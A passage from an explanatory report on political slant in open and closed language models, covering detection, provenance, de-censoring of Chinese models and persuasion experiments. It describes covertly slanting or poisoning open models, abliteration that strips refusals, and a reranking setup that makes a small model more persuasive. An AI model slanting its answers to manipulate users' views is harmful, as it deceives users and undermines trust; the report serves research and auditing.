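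They checked these features by strengthening or weakening them while the models ran. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made it produce propaganda, while weakening it led to a more truthful answer. Strengthening the American feature turned a balanced answer from Llama into a claim of American superiority. The same changes had almost no effect on the other model.

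This approach can find a developer's own slant without an earlier version of the model, but it needs a lot of human judgement. Most of the features that appeared in only one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken searched the list for worrying ones, and earlier research had already led them to expect political features. They make no claim about whether the features came from deliberate training or from the data. Neither model is neutral, and if both lean the same way, the comparison won't reveal it because the lean will be among the features they share. This limitation matters because most models lean left on political questionnaires.

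### Records of a model's origin

With good records, an auditor can identify which original to use. Zingg and colleagues describe a hash check for this. A developer can also sign a release with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who published the file, which would expose a lookalike upload such as PoisonGPT. Neither a hash nor a signature can show that an openly altered version is free of inserted slant.

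People who upload a derivative usually describe it in a model card, a page that can name the original model and the training data, but they can leave things out or make them up. Even if the card named the wrong original, an auditor could probably identify the right one by comparing the derivative's weights with those of a few public models, because a normal fine-tune in Khilar's experiments changed the weights by only about 0.1% of their overall size. The auditor couldn't confirm the training data this way.

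Sharing platforms such as Hugging Face scan uploads for malicious software, but a slanted model doesn't need to contain any. Haselhorst and colleagues think a platform could eventually run their kind of test on every new upload. At present, each test requires fine-tuning a whole reference model, and a person has to interpret the results.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original, and the duties then cover only the modification. Agiza and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a political slant with a single graphics processor, using far less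 than a third of the computing power Meta used to train it. People who add a slant with so little computing power therefore generally don't have to document it under these rules.

### What outsiders can see of closed models

Outsiders can test a closed model with prompts, within the limits its provider sets, and this can reveal a slant that appears in ordinary use. A business that fine-tunes a closed model through the provider can also compare its version with the standard one, though the people who use the business's product generally can't.

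An outsider can't subtract a closed model's weights from another model's, inspect its internal activity or calculate a hash to confirm that it hasn't changed since an earlier test. Changes between versions can be large. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* cites tests in which the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Some services also adapt to a user's past conversations, so two testers may get different answers to the same question.

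A fully closed model returns text without the probabilities behind it, so an output comparison like Bulut's isn't possible. Asking the model how likely it was to give a different answer doesn't solve this, because a model can't directly read its own probabilities. The paper suggests that providers could let researchers choose an exact version, keep old versions available and give credible assurances about both. No provider seemed to do all three when the paper came out in March 2026.

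The providers can give selected outsiders more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

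Evaluators with this kind of access may be able to examine things that customers can't, but they don't necessarily look for political slant. METR mainly studies what AI agents can do on their own and whether people can keep them under control, so its work with a company doesn't mean that anyone independent has checked the company's models for slant. OpenAI and Anthropic test their models for political balance, but they design and run those tests themselves.

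## Removing a slant from an open model

Anyone who finds a slant in an open-weight model can try to train it out. The AI search company Perplexity made a well-known attempt with *R1 1776*, a version of DeepSeek-R1 it released in February 2025. Outsiders have had more success removing refusals than changing how a model frames its answers, so a model that now answers every question may still give its original developer's version of events.

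### R1 1776

DeepSeek-R1 answered many sensitive questions with the Chinese government's position. According to eWeek, researchers asked it how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. DeepSeek-R1 repeated China's claim to the island and made no financial prediction. R1 1776 gave a financial analysis, which included the risk that China might retaliate with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

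To make the new version, Perplexity had experts list about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors, then built a classifier to recognise questions on those topics in several languages. TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release* reports that this produced a dataset of 40,000 prompts from users who had consented. Perplexity also gathered factual answers to questions on the censored topics and trained the model on the resulting data, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. Agiza and colleagues used the same basic method, fine-tuning on chosen answers, to push Llama 3 to the left and right.

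Perplexity tested the resulting model, R1 1776, on more than 1,000 questions in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges estimated how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. The company reports that the model is fully uncensored and reasons as well as before, and describes its answers as "unbiased, accurate, and factual". The test doesn't establish that they are unbiased, because a model can answer every question directly and still favour one side. Perplexity also chose the training topics and the test questions, so a good score may not carry over to subjects it left out.

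Outside research on de-censored models in general gives more reason for caution. Colville and colleagues found that some retrained models went back to official Chinese positions when a sensitive question contained a typo. They also cite research in which de-censored models became censored again after compression, so testing the full-size release wouldn't show whether a compressed copy is censored.

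### Correction or new slant

A reader who accepts Beijing's account of Taiwan would see R1 1776, named for the year of the US Declaration of Independence, as a copy that an American company has slanted. The same method could train a model to give any set of answers, so its use doesn't show whether a slant was removed or added.

Some models built on Chinese ones contain censorship that suits a different government. Colville and colleagues report that models Indian companies built on DeepSeek in early 2025 refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. They also tested a model that a university in the United Arab Emirates had built on Qwen2.5. When asked about abuses in UAE-run prisons in Yemen, it gave the facts in English, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable.

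A standard for telling corrections from new slants has to come from outside the model. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) proposes one for questions about Taiwan. Ju-Chun Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, takes the position in the paper that Taiwan is not part of the People's Republic of China. The proposal separates questions of fact, such as who governs the island, from questions about what should happen, such as whether independence is desirable. Testers would score factual answers against the constitution and laws of the Republic of China (Taiwan's official name) and against who actually governs. They would report answers to the other questions as opinions, and wouldn't treat a refusal to take sides on those questions as censorship.

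Ko argues that Taiwan's main parties all accept this constitution in practice, but Beijing doesn't, so not everyone can use it as a reference. How Taiwan is actually governed is a firmer test, because anyone can check who issues passports and currency in Taipei, whatever they think of the island's rightful status. By that standard, training a model to acknowledge that Taiwan elects its own president is a correction, while training it to argue that Taiwan should become independent adds a slant.

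Keyword scoring can also fail answers that don't assert Beijing's position. Ko applied the keyword lists of two existing benchmarks, one of them Ko's own, to the answers in the study. Of the 89 answers from Nvidia's original model that failed, 64 didn't assert Beijing's position, and most of those attributed it to China's government or denied it. A developer who retrained a model to pass such a test could end up teaching it not to mention that China claims Taiwan.

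### Uncensored models and Taiwan

Abliteration is a narrower repair than retraining because it only edits a model's weights to suppress its tendency to refuse, and adds no new information. People share the resulting models as "uncensored", and some users assume they are free of political censorship too. Ko tested this assumption on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by comparing a heavily compressed copy of each with an abliterated build made by others.

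The models judged 22 pairs of opposing statements. Sixteen pairs were about Taiwan's sovereignty and three were about the Tiananmen protests of 1989. The other three, about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, served as a control. Ko presented every statement in English, in Chinese with the Traditional characters used in Taiwan, and in Chinese with the Simplified characters used in mainland China. The two Chinese versions differed only in their characters.

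For each pair of statements, Ko took the probability that the model said yes to the one consistent with Taiwan's position, or with the documented record of 1989, and subtracted the probability that it said yes to the one consistent with Beijing's position. A model that accepted the first statement 90% of the time and the second 20% would score +0.7 on that pair. The index averages these differences over all the pairs. It ranges from +1, for a model that always accepts the first kind of statement and rejects the second, to −1, for a model that does the reverse. A score of 0 means the model favours neither. Because of the subtraction, a model can't raise its score by saying yes more often to everything.

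| Model | Taiwan, Traditional | Taiwan, Simplified | Taiwan, English | 1989, Traditional | 1989, Simplified | 1989, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 | +0.34 | +0.20 | +0.43 |
| Nvidia, abliterated | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 | +0.43 | +0.30 | +0.49 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 | +0.09 | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| Qwen, abliterated | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 | +0.52 | +0.42 | +0.67 |
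| Qwen, abliterated, with system prompt | +0.97 | +0.95 | +0.93 | +0.90 | +0.86 | +0.82 |

Abliteration changed the Nvidia model's scores on Taiwan by at most 0.06. Whether a statement was written in Simplified or Traditional characters mattered far more. The original model's probability of answering yes to "Taiwan is part of the PRC" was 0.91 in Simplified and 0.06 in Traditional. Its scores on the control statements hardly differed between the two scripts, so the model wasn't simply worse at reading Simplified Chinese.

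The Nvidia model, however, is a weak test of what removing refusals does. The original refused only once in 243 answers to open questions, and the edit took only partial effect in some parts of the model. The edit mainly made the model more likely to say yes. In Traditional characters, the probability of answering yes to "Is Taiwan a country?" rose from 0.22 to 0.51, and for one wording of "Is Taiwan part of the PRC?" it rose from 0.42 to 0.60. A tester who asked only the second question might conclude that the refusals had been hiding a pro-Beijing view. Ko drew that conclusion from a small pilot study and dropped it after the full study.

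Qwen had more to remove. In the original, 23 of the 27 answers about 1989 were refusals, and none mentioned that the army fired on civilians. The abliterated build refused nothing. Its scores on Taiwan rose by 0.21 to 0.34 (calculated before rounding), and those on 1989 rose further. It also accepted Beijing's statements less often, so it wasn't simply agreeing more. Removing the refusals seems to have removed some of the framing as well, which Ko would expect if Alibaba had trained the two together. But the abliterated file also stores 89 of its 144 edited components at higher precision than the original does, which may have affected the answers.

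The abliterated Qwen still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the PRC, with a probability of 0.77 in Traditional characters, 0.98 in Simplified and 0.80 in English. It called Taiwan an "inalienable" or "integral" part of China in 115 of 243 open answers, down from 166. It also used official Chinese names for the events of 1989, such as "political turmoil", as if they were the ordinary names. In Simplified characters, it was more likely than not to accept that the protests were a "counter-revolutionary riot", and also that they were a peaceful movement for democracy.

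The answers depend partly on what the question calls the island. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and named the PRC in full, every model's score rose, by 0.10 to 0.33. The abliterated Qwen then affirmed that the island is part of the PRC only in Simplified characters (0.80), and mostly rejected the claim in Traditional characters (0.33) and in English (0.09). When the question said "Taiwan", the abliterated model still took Beijing's position in all three versions.

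A four-sentence system prompt had a much larger effect than abliteration. It told the model, among other things, that the Republic of China (Taiwan) is a sovereign state and that the PRC has not had jurisdiction over it since 1949. With this prompt, the abliterated Qwen scored between +0.93 and +0.97 on Taiwan. The prompt supplies the answers to the test, so the scores measure how readily the model follows instructions. Ko assumes that a prompt stating Beijing's position would work equally well, but didn't try one. The scores on 1989 also rose, although the prompt didn't mention it. Everyone who deploys the model has to add the prompt themselves.

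Ko also steered the abliterated Nvidia model's internal activity towards Taiwan's position, which raised its scores on eight new pairs of statements by 0.04 to 0.06. Steering in the opposite direction lowered them by 0.07 to 0.11. The scores had less room to rise because they were already high. As in the experiment by Gurgurov and colleagues, the same method worked in both directions.

The sample is small, with 22 pairs of statements and one abliterated build of each model. Four of the 16 sovereignty pairs are at least partly about what should or will happen, and by Ko's own standard these belong in a separate count. The 95% interval for the abliterated Qwen's score on Taiwan in Simplified characters runs from −0.41 to +0.11, so the direction of its lean there is uncertain.

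### Models that other companies build on Chinese ones

In a report for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including Chinese developers and foreign companies that had built on Chinese models. They looked for the Chinese government's "information guidance", which covers the choice of facts as well as refusals, and found some in every company's models. None of the developers that had tried to retrain or de-censor a Chinese model had removed all of the guidance.

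They think the likely reason is the cost of retraining, and add that most developers don't know enough about China. A developer who checks only for well-known subjects such as Tiananmen will miss others. For example, when DeepSeek's model was asked how many children died in badly built schools in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, it gave no figure and described the government's swift response.

One of the models was NurAI, a chatbot for Muslim users that the Malaysian company Zetrix built on DeepSeek V3. It gave a balanced answer in English about "the history of Taiwan as its own country". When the testers wrote "it's" instead of "its", the chatbot replied that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. Colville and colleagues interpret this as a return to the original model's training. But the testers repeated each question only a few times, so the difference could be due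 to chance.

NurAI also doesn't show that removing a slant is difficult, because DeepSeek's own staff helped build it and Zetrix may never have tried to remove one. Many companies choose a Chinese model because it is cheap and capable, then train it mainly to improve its Japanese or Malay. Their products show how much slant remains after ordinary further training, but a more determined effort might remove more.

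Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, measured how much of Qwen's slant remained in four Japanese models built on it. They asked the models 300 questions in Chinese about subversion, national security and separatism, taken from a test set published by a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University. They then searched the answers for phrases that signal a refusal or a reservation, such as "I cannot answer" or "As an AI language model".

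| Models | Answers with a refusal or reservation |
|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models, average | 40.7% |
| Japanese derivative A | 0% |
| Japanese derivative B | 0% |
| Japanese derivative C | 11.0% |
| Japanese derivative D | 35.7% |
| 4 Llama models, average | 5.8% |

All four Japanese models had been trained further on Japanese text, so that training alone doesn't explain why only two of them stopped refusing. The phrases are also an imperfect sign of political censorship, because some of the questions ask for help spreading false information, which a cautious model from any country might refuse. Llama 2 13B refused 21.3% of the time.

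A phrase count also misses framing. Derivative C called Taiwan an inseparable part of China, and derivative D called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive", but neither answer, as translated in the paper, contains any of the listed phrases. However, when Ito and Takaguchi read the other two derivatives' answers, they found that these had lost much of their political character as well. This is evidence for the transparency view, since outsiders had apparently removed much of a developer's slant, perhaps without intending to.

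### Why refusals go more easily than framing

Earlier research that Ko cites found that a single pattern of activity inside a chat model largely controls whether it refuses, so one edit can suppress refusals on many subjects at once. Refusals also tend to use the same few phrases, so a developer can easily find them, collect training examples and check whether they are gone.

Framing consists of many separate habits, such as which name a model uses for an event, which facts it leaves out and whose claims it presents as its own. A model can learn these from its training text, including the state media that Waight and colleagues traced. Ko sampled 740,000 Chinese web documents. Among those that mention Taiwan, documents in Simplified characters contained terms typical of Beijing's framing 3.7 times as often as those in Traditional characters. Neither model necessarily trained on these documents,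 but the difference may explain why the same sentence gets different answers in the two scripts.

Suppressing refusals leaves these habits in place. To change them, a trainer has to know what the old answers left out and supply better ones on each subject, probably in several languages. Ko tried a shortcut, steering the abliterated Nvidia model with a single direction that distinguished the two scripts. The gap between the model's scores in the two scripts was 0.39 on the statements used for this test, and it changed by no more than 0.02 at any setting that left the model working normally.

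Colville and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero has almost no information guidance, while a later DeepSeek model, R1-0528, has some of the most. This suggests that much of DeepSeek's framing comes from post-training rather than from bulk text. If so, a developer who wants a less slanted model may do better to start from a different version than to repair the most popular one.

Newer models may also have fewer refusals to remove. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four generations of Qwen models that can read images, mostly by asking them to describe politically sensitive pictures. Refusals fell from 9.0% of answers in the oldest model to 4.6% in the newest, while answers that advanced the Chinese government's account rose from 4.8% to 33.0%. One such answer described a column of tanks near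 Tiananmen Square as a military parade.

The increase may be partly due to other changes. The newest model's answers were about four times as long as the oldest's, which left more room for official phrases, and the models also differed in size and design. An AI judge produced these figures, and the human experts who checked a sample agreed with one another much less about framing than about refusals. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether the framing could be removed. They found that a keyword search caught 73% of refusals but only 4.6% of the answers with official framing, so a developer who used such a search to check a repair would miss nearly all the answers that still had it.

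### Correcting a closed model

The developer of a closed model can correct it for every user at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. Perplexity's version of DeepSeek-R1 helps only the people who choose it. It does not change DeepSeek's own app or the copies of the original that people had already downloaded.

Users of a closed model depend on its developer to correct a slant. They can write a prompt, complain or switch to another service. Ko's success with a system prompt suggests that prompts may work better than expected, but Ko was running an open model and controlled all of its instructions. On a closed service, the user's prompt has to work alongside hidden instructions and filters. The user also has to know about the slant to write a prompt that corrects it.

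Complaints work best when a slant is obvious. For example, users could object to Grok's instruction about Elon Musk and Donald Trump because it appeared in the displayed reasoning. Users are less likely to complain about missing facts, because most won't know that anything is missing. Switching to another service helps only if that service doesn't have the same slant.

Outsiders also can't examine how a developer corrected a closed model. Lin's account implies that a filter that blocks a biased answer may look the same to them as retraining that removed the bias. The developer can undo either in a later update. An outsider who corrects an open model can publish the new weights for others to compare with the original, and anyone who downloads them can keep that version. The outsider also doesn't need the developer's agreement, which matters most when the developer chose the slant and sees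 nothing to correct.

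## How many people a slant reaches and whether it changes minds

An outsider who slants an open model still needs people to use it, and Ball and Hackemann doubt that many would. Download figures partly support them, because most altered models get very few downloads. But those figures don't count the customers of companies that build products on open models. Even a slant that reaches many people matters less if it doesn't change their opinions, and researchers have run experiments to test whether it does.

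### Downloads of open models

In August 2026 Alibaba said that its Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads and had more than 300,000 derivatives. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives the 3 billion as the total for the previous six months, but *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (CCPIT, 2026), a China Daily article on a Chinese trade body's website, calls it a cumulative total across all platforms. Hugging Face counted about 2.05 billion downloads of Qwen on its platform in 2026 by August, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. The platform hosts 151,448 Qwen derivatives, and it found that people added roughly 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of the year, according to Constellation Research.

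Most of these derivatives probably have few users. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), 85.6% of the nearly 3 million public models on the platform have fewer than 200 downloads each, while 1.5% of the models account for 99.2% of all downloads. A slanted model from an unknown uploader will probably reach very few people.

Repackagers are much better placed to reach people. Groups such as LM Studio and mlx-community compress other developers' models and make them easier to run. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports that intermediaries like these accounted for more than 22% of downloads in 2025. The figure comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 851,000 models.

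Many people who run models on their own computers use a file format called GGUF. The AI Wire reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen itself published only 54. The official ones may still be the most popular, since these figures count conversions rather than downloads. Anyone who uses one of the others has to trust that the repackager changed only the format. Some repackaged copies are also fine-tuned further, which could pass a slant on again. None of these sources suggests that a repackager has added a slant, but a dishonest repackager, or someone who broke into its account, would immediately reach many people.

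### Why downloads are not users

A model can have far more downloads than users, because software often fetches the same file again, for instance whenever a new server starts. One small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. It turns text into lists of numbers that other software uses for search, and it doesn't write text, so it can't argue for a party. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion for 1%. The models that people are likely to ask about politics probably account for a small share of downloads.

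A model can also have far more users than downloads. A company can download a derivative once and use it to answer millions of customers, who see only the product's name. CCPIT notes that one popular open model can underlie thousands of products that its developer doesn't run. Hugging Face's figures don't count this private use. A company may also release a model built on one that another company trained. According to The AI Wire, most American releases above 100 billion weights in 2026 build on Chinese models.

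### The audience of the closed assistants

OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' news brief of 3 December 2026, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The weekly figure was 900 million in February. In October Alphabet said its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year earlier according to Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The two totals aren't directly comparable because each company counts its own users, OpenAI by week and Alphabet by month.

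Hugging Face counts file downloads, so nobody can convert its figures into a number of users to compare with ChatGPT's. But a change to ChatGPT would reach all its users at once, while an outsider who alters an open-weight model has to attract users individually or persuade a company that already has users to adopt it.

### Demonstrations and real cases

PoisonGPT was an openly announced demonstration, and researchers made the slanted models in *PoliTune* and the test models in *AuditBench*. These models show what an outsider could do to an open-weight model, but they aren't evidence that anyone has secretly released an altered one to the public.

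The nearest real cases are the derivatives from India and the United Arab Emirates that Colville and colleagues describe, which shielded those countries' governments from some criticism. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which trained the original models, are unlikely to have chosen these slants. But the tests don't show that anyone inserted them on purpose, or how many people used the derivatives. Perplexity changed the politics of DeepSeek-R1 on purpose, but did so openly. None of these is a documented case of a covertly slanted derivative in wide use.

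Such a case could easily escape notice. A product's customers may not know which model it uses, and a slant on one company or one border dispute appears only when somebody asks about it. A business that found a slant in its own chatbot would have little reason to announce it. Investigators also have less information about how models were trained. The Decoder reports that the share of popular open models with disclosed training data fell from nearly 80% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. A lack of reported incidents would therefore be weak evidence that nobody has tried. However, a slant that changed many people's minds would have to appear in many answers, which would make it easier to find.

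### Experiments on opinion

Three large studies measured whether talking to a model changes political views. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, 2024) gave people a chatbot with a hidden slant. In the other two studies, the chatbot tried to persuade people. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had it argue for a candidate before national elections, and Vargiu and Nai (*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025) summarise that study's results. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025) had 19 models argue for positions on 707 British political issues.

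| Experiment | Participants | Immediate effect | What remained after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher, Feng and colleagues | 299 US Democrats and Republicans | Up to 6.6% of a city budget moved to or from one service | Not measured |
| Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, US election | 2,306 US citizens | 2–3 points on a 100-point scale | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 UK adults | 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, on average | 36–42% (GPT-4o only) |

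The first experiment is the closest to a covertly slanted product, because nobody told the participants that the model might be biased. Fisher, Feng and colleagues slanted GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions before each message. Participants first asked it about unfamiliar subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage and which conservatives tend to support. Among Democrats, the odds of a more favourable change of opinion on such conservative causes were about 2.7 times as high with the conservative model as with the neutral one.

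The conservative model reduced support in both parties for causes that liberals tend to favor, but the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one. Fisher, Feng and colleagues explain that the neutral model, though not deliberately slanted, had already moved people to the left, which left little room for a further shift.

In a second task, participants divided a city's spare funds among four services and then discussed their choices with the model. Democrats who used the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal model cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

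The slanted models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one, but the conservative model emphasised security more and the liberal one emphasised fairness more. This difference in emphasis resembles the framing that survives in some de-censored Chinese models. About 54% of the participants with a slanted model recognised its bias, and they seemed to shift as much as those who didn't. The sample was too small to rule out that noticing the bias gave some protection.

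### Attempts to persuade

The other two experiments had far more participants, but their models openly argued for one side. According to *Nature*'s press release on the election study, the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Someone who asks a slanted assistant for information gets no such warning, and may trust it more. But the assistant may mention the subject only in passing, instead of arguing for several minutes.

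According to Vargiu and Nai, the US shift of 2–3 points was larger than the average effect of political advertising, which changes vote choices by less than one percentage point on a realistic estimate. However, the shift was measured on a scale of support for a candidate, not in votes, and a voter who moves from 20 to 23 on that scale will still vote for the opponent. David Rand, a co-author of both persuasion studies, told Scientific American that the US shift was "not a huge effect".

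The size of the shift depended on the subject. Most Americans already had firm views on Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, but a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs was less familiar, and opinions on it shifted by more than ten points. Brewminate, citing *Nature*'s news coverage, also reports an average shift of ten points in the experiments in Canada and Poland.

In the British experiments, conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and people who initially disagreed with the model's position moved by 15.2 points. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by GPT-4o. The difference was 2.9 points, which implies that the message alone moved readers by about seven points. People who only read text written by a slanted model might therefore change their minds too.

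Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded people mostly by supplying many factual claims. Some of the claims were false, but when the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive. A slanted model that selects true facts might therefore persuade people just as well as one that states falsehoods, and an auditor who checks its statements one by one would find no errors.

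All these effects come from paid volunteers. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would hold such long political conversations by choice.

### Small open models trained to persuade

The British study also tested whether an outsider could make a small open model very persuasive. Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, initially moved opinions by about 6 points. Extra training methods raised this to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems.

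The increase came from adding a second model, not from fine-tuning Llama's weights, which matters for anyone who wants to distribute such a model. Llama wrote at least 12 replies at every turn, and the second model predicted how much each would change the user's mind and chose the best. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment added only 0.26 points across the small Llama and a much larger one, which could be chance.

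An uploader can't put this two-model arrangement into one altered Llama file, but it suits a campaign or company that runs its own chatbot. The second model, which chose the replies, was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service on 56,283 conversations with paid participants. Someone could train an open model to choose the replies instead, or train Llama directly on the chosen replies, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test either.

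The developer of a closed model can change the model's persuasiveness by a similar amount in an ordinary update. When the researchers directly compared two versions of GPT-4o, the one from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, but it was also less accurate.

### Combining reach and effect

A rough measure of a slant's total effect multiplies three numbers:

total shift = people reached × share who discuss the subject × average shift per person

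The table applies this to three imaginary cases. The first uses ChatGPT's weekly audience. The other two audiences are guesses, and so is the 1% share of users who discuss the subject. The half-point shift is also a guess, set well below the experimental results because a slight slant in ordinary answers isn't a sustained argument. The 3-point shift is the top of the range for the US election, and the 6-point shift comes from the small Llama without its second model.

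| Case | People reached | Share who discuss the subject | Average shift | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed assistant with a slight slant | 1.2 billion | 1% | 0.5 points | 6,000,000 |
| Altered model inside a popular product | 10 million | 1% | 3 points | 300,000 |
| Altered model that individuals download | 50,000 | 1% | 6 points | 3,000 |

On these assumptions, the downloaded model would need 100 million users to match the closed assistant, even though it shifts each person's views 12 times as far. This supports Ball and Hackemann. The product's total is much closer to the assistant's, and would equal it if 20% of the product's users discussed the subject, as they might in a news or election app.

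The effect would fade in all three cases. If 40% of a shift remains after a month and each new conversation has the same effect as the first, the total shift in a person who has one such conversation every month would level off at about 1.7 times the original. None of these experiments tested repeated exposure over months, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

The calculation also assumes that the assistant pushes everyone the same way. Timoneda found that GPT-5.5 gave liberal users a more liberal answer on abortion than it gave conservative users. Such a model might drive people further apart without changing the average. An effect of half a point is also too small for most experiments to detect, and the 299 participants in the hidden-slant experiment would have been far too few. A developer's slight slant could therefore have a large total effect that nobody had measured.

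A model's worldwide user count is a poor guide to its influence on a local election. ChatGPT's weekly users are roughly 15% of the world's population, so it might reach 150,000 of a million voters. A local-language assistant built on an altered model might reach 100,000 of the same voters. If the same share of each group discussed the election, and the shifts were again 0.5 points for ChatGPT and 3 points for the altered model, the altered model would have four times ChatGPT's effect.
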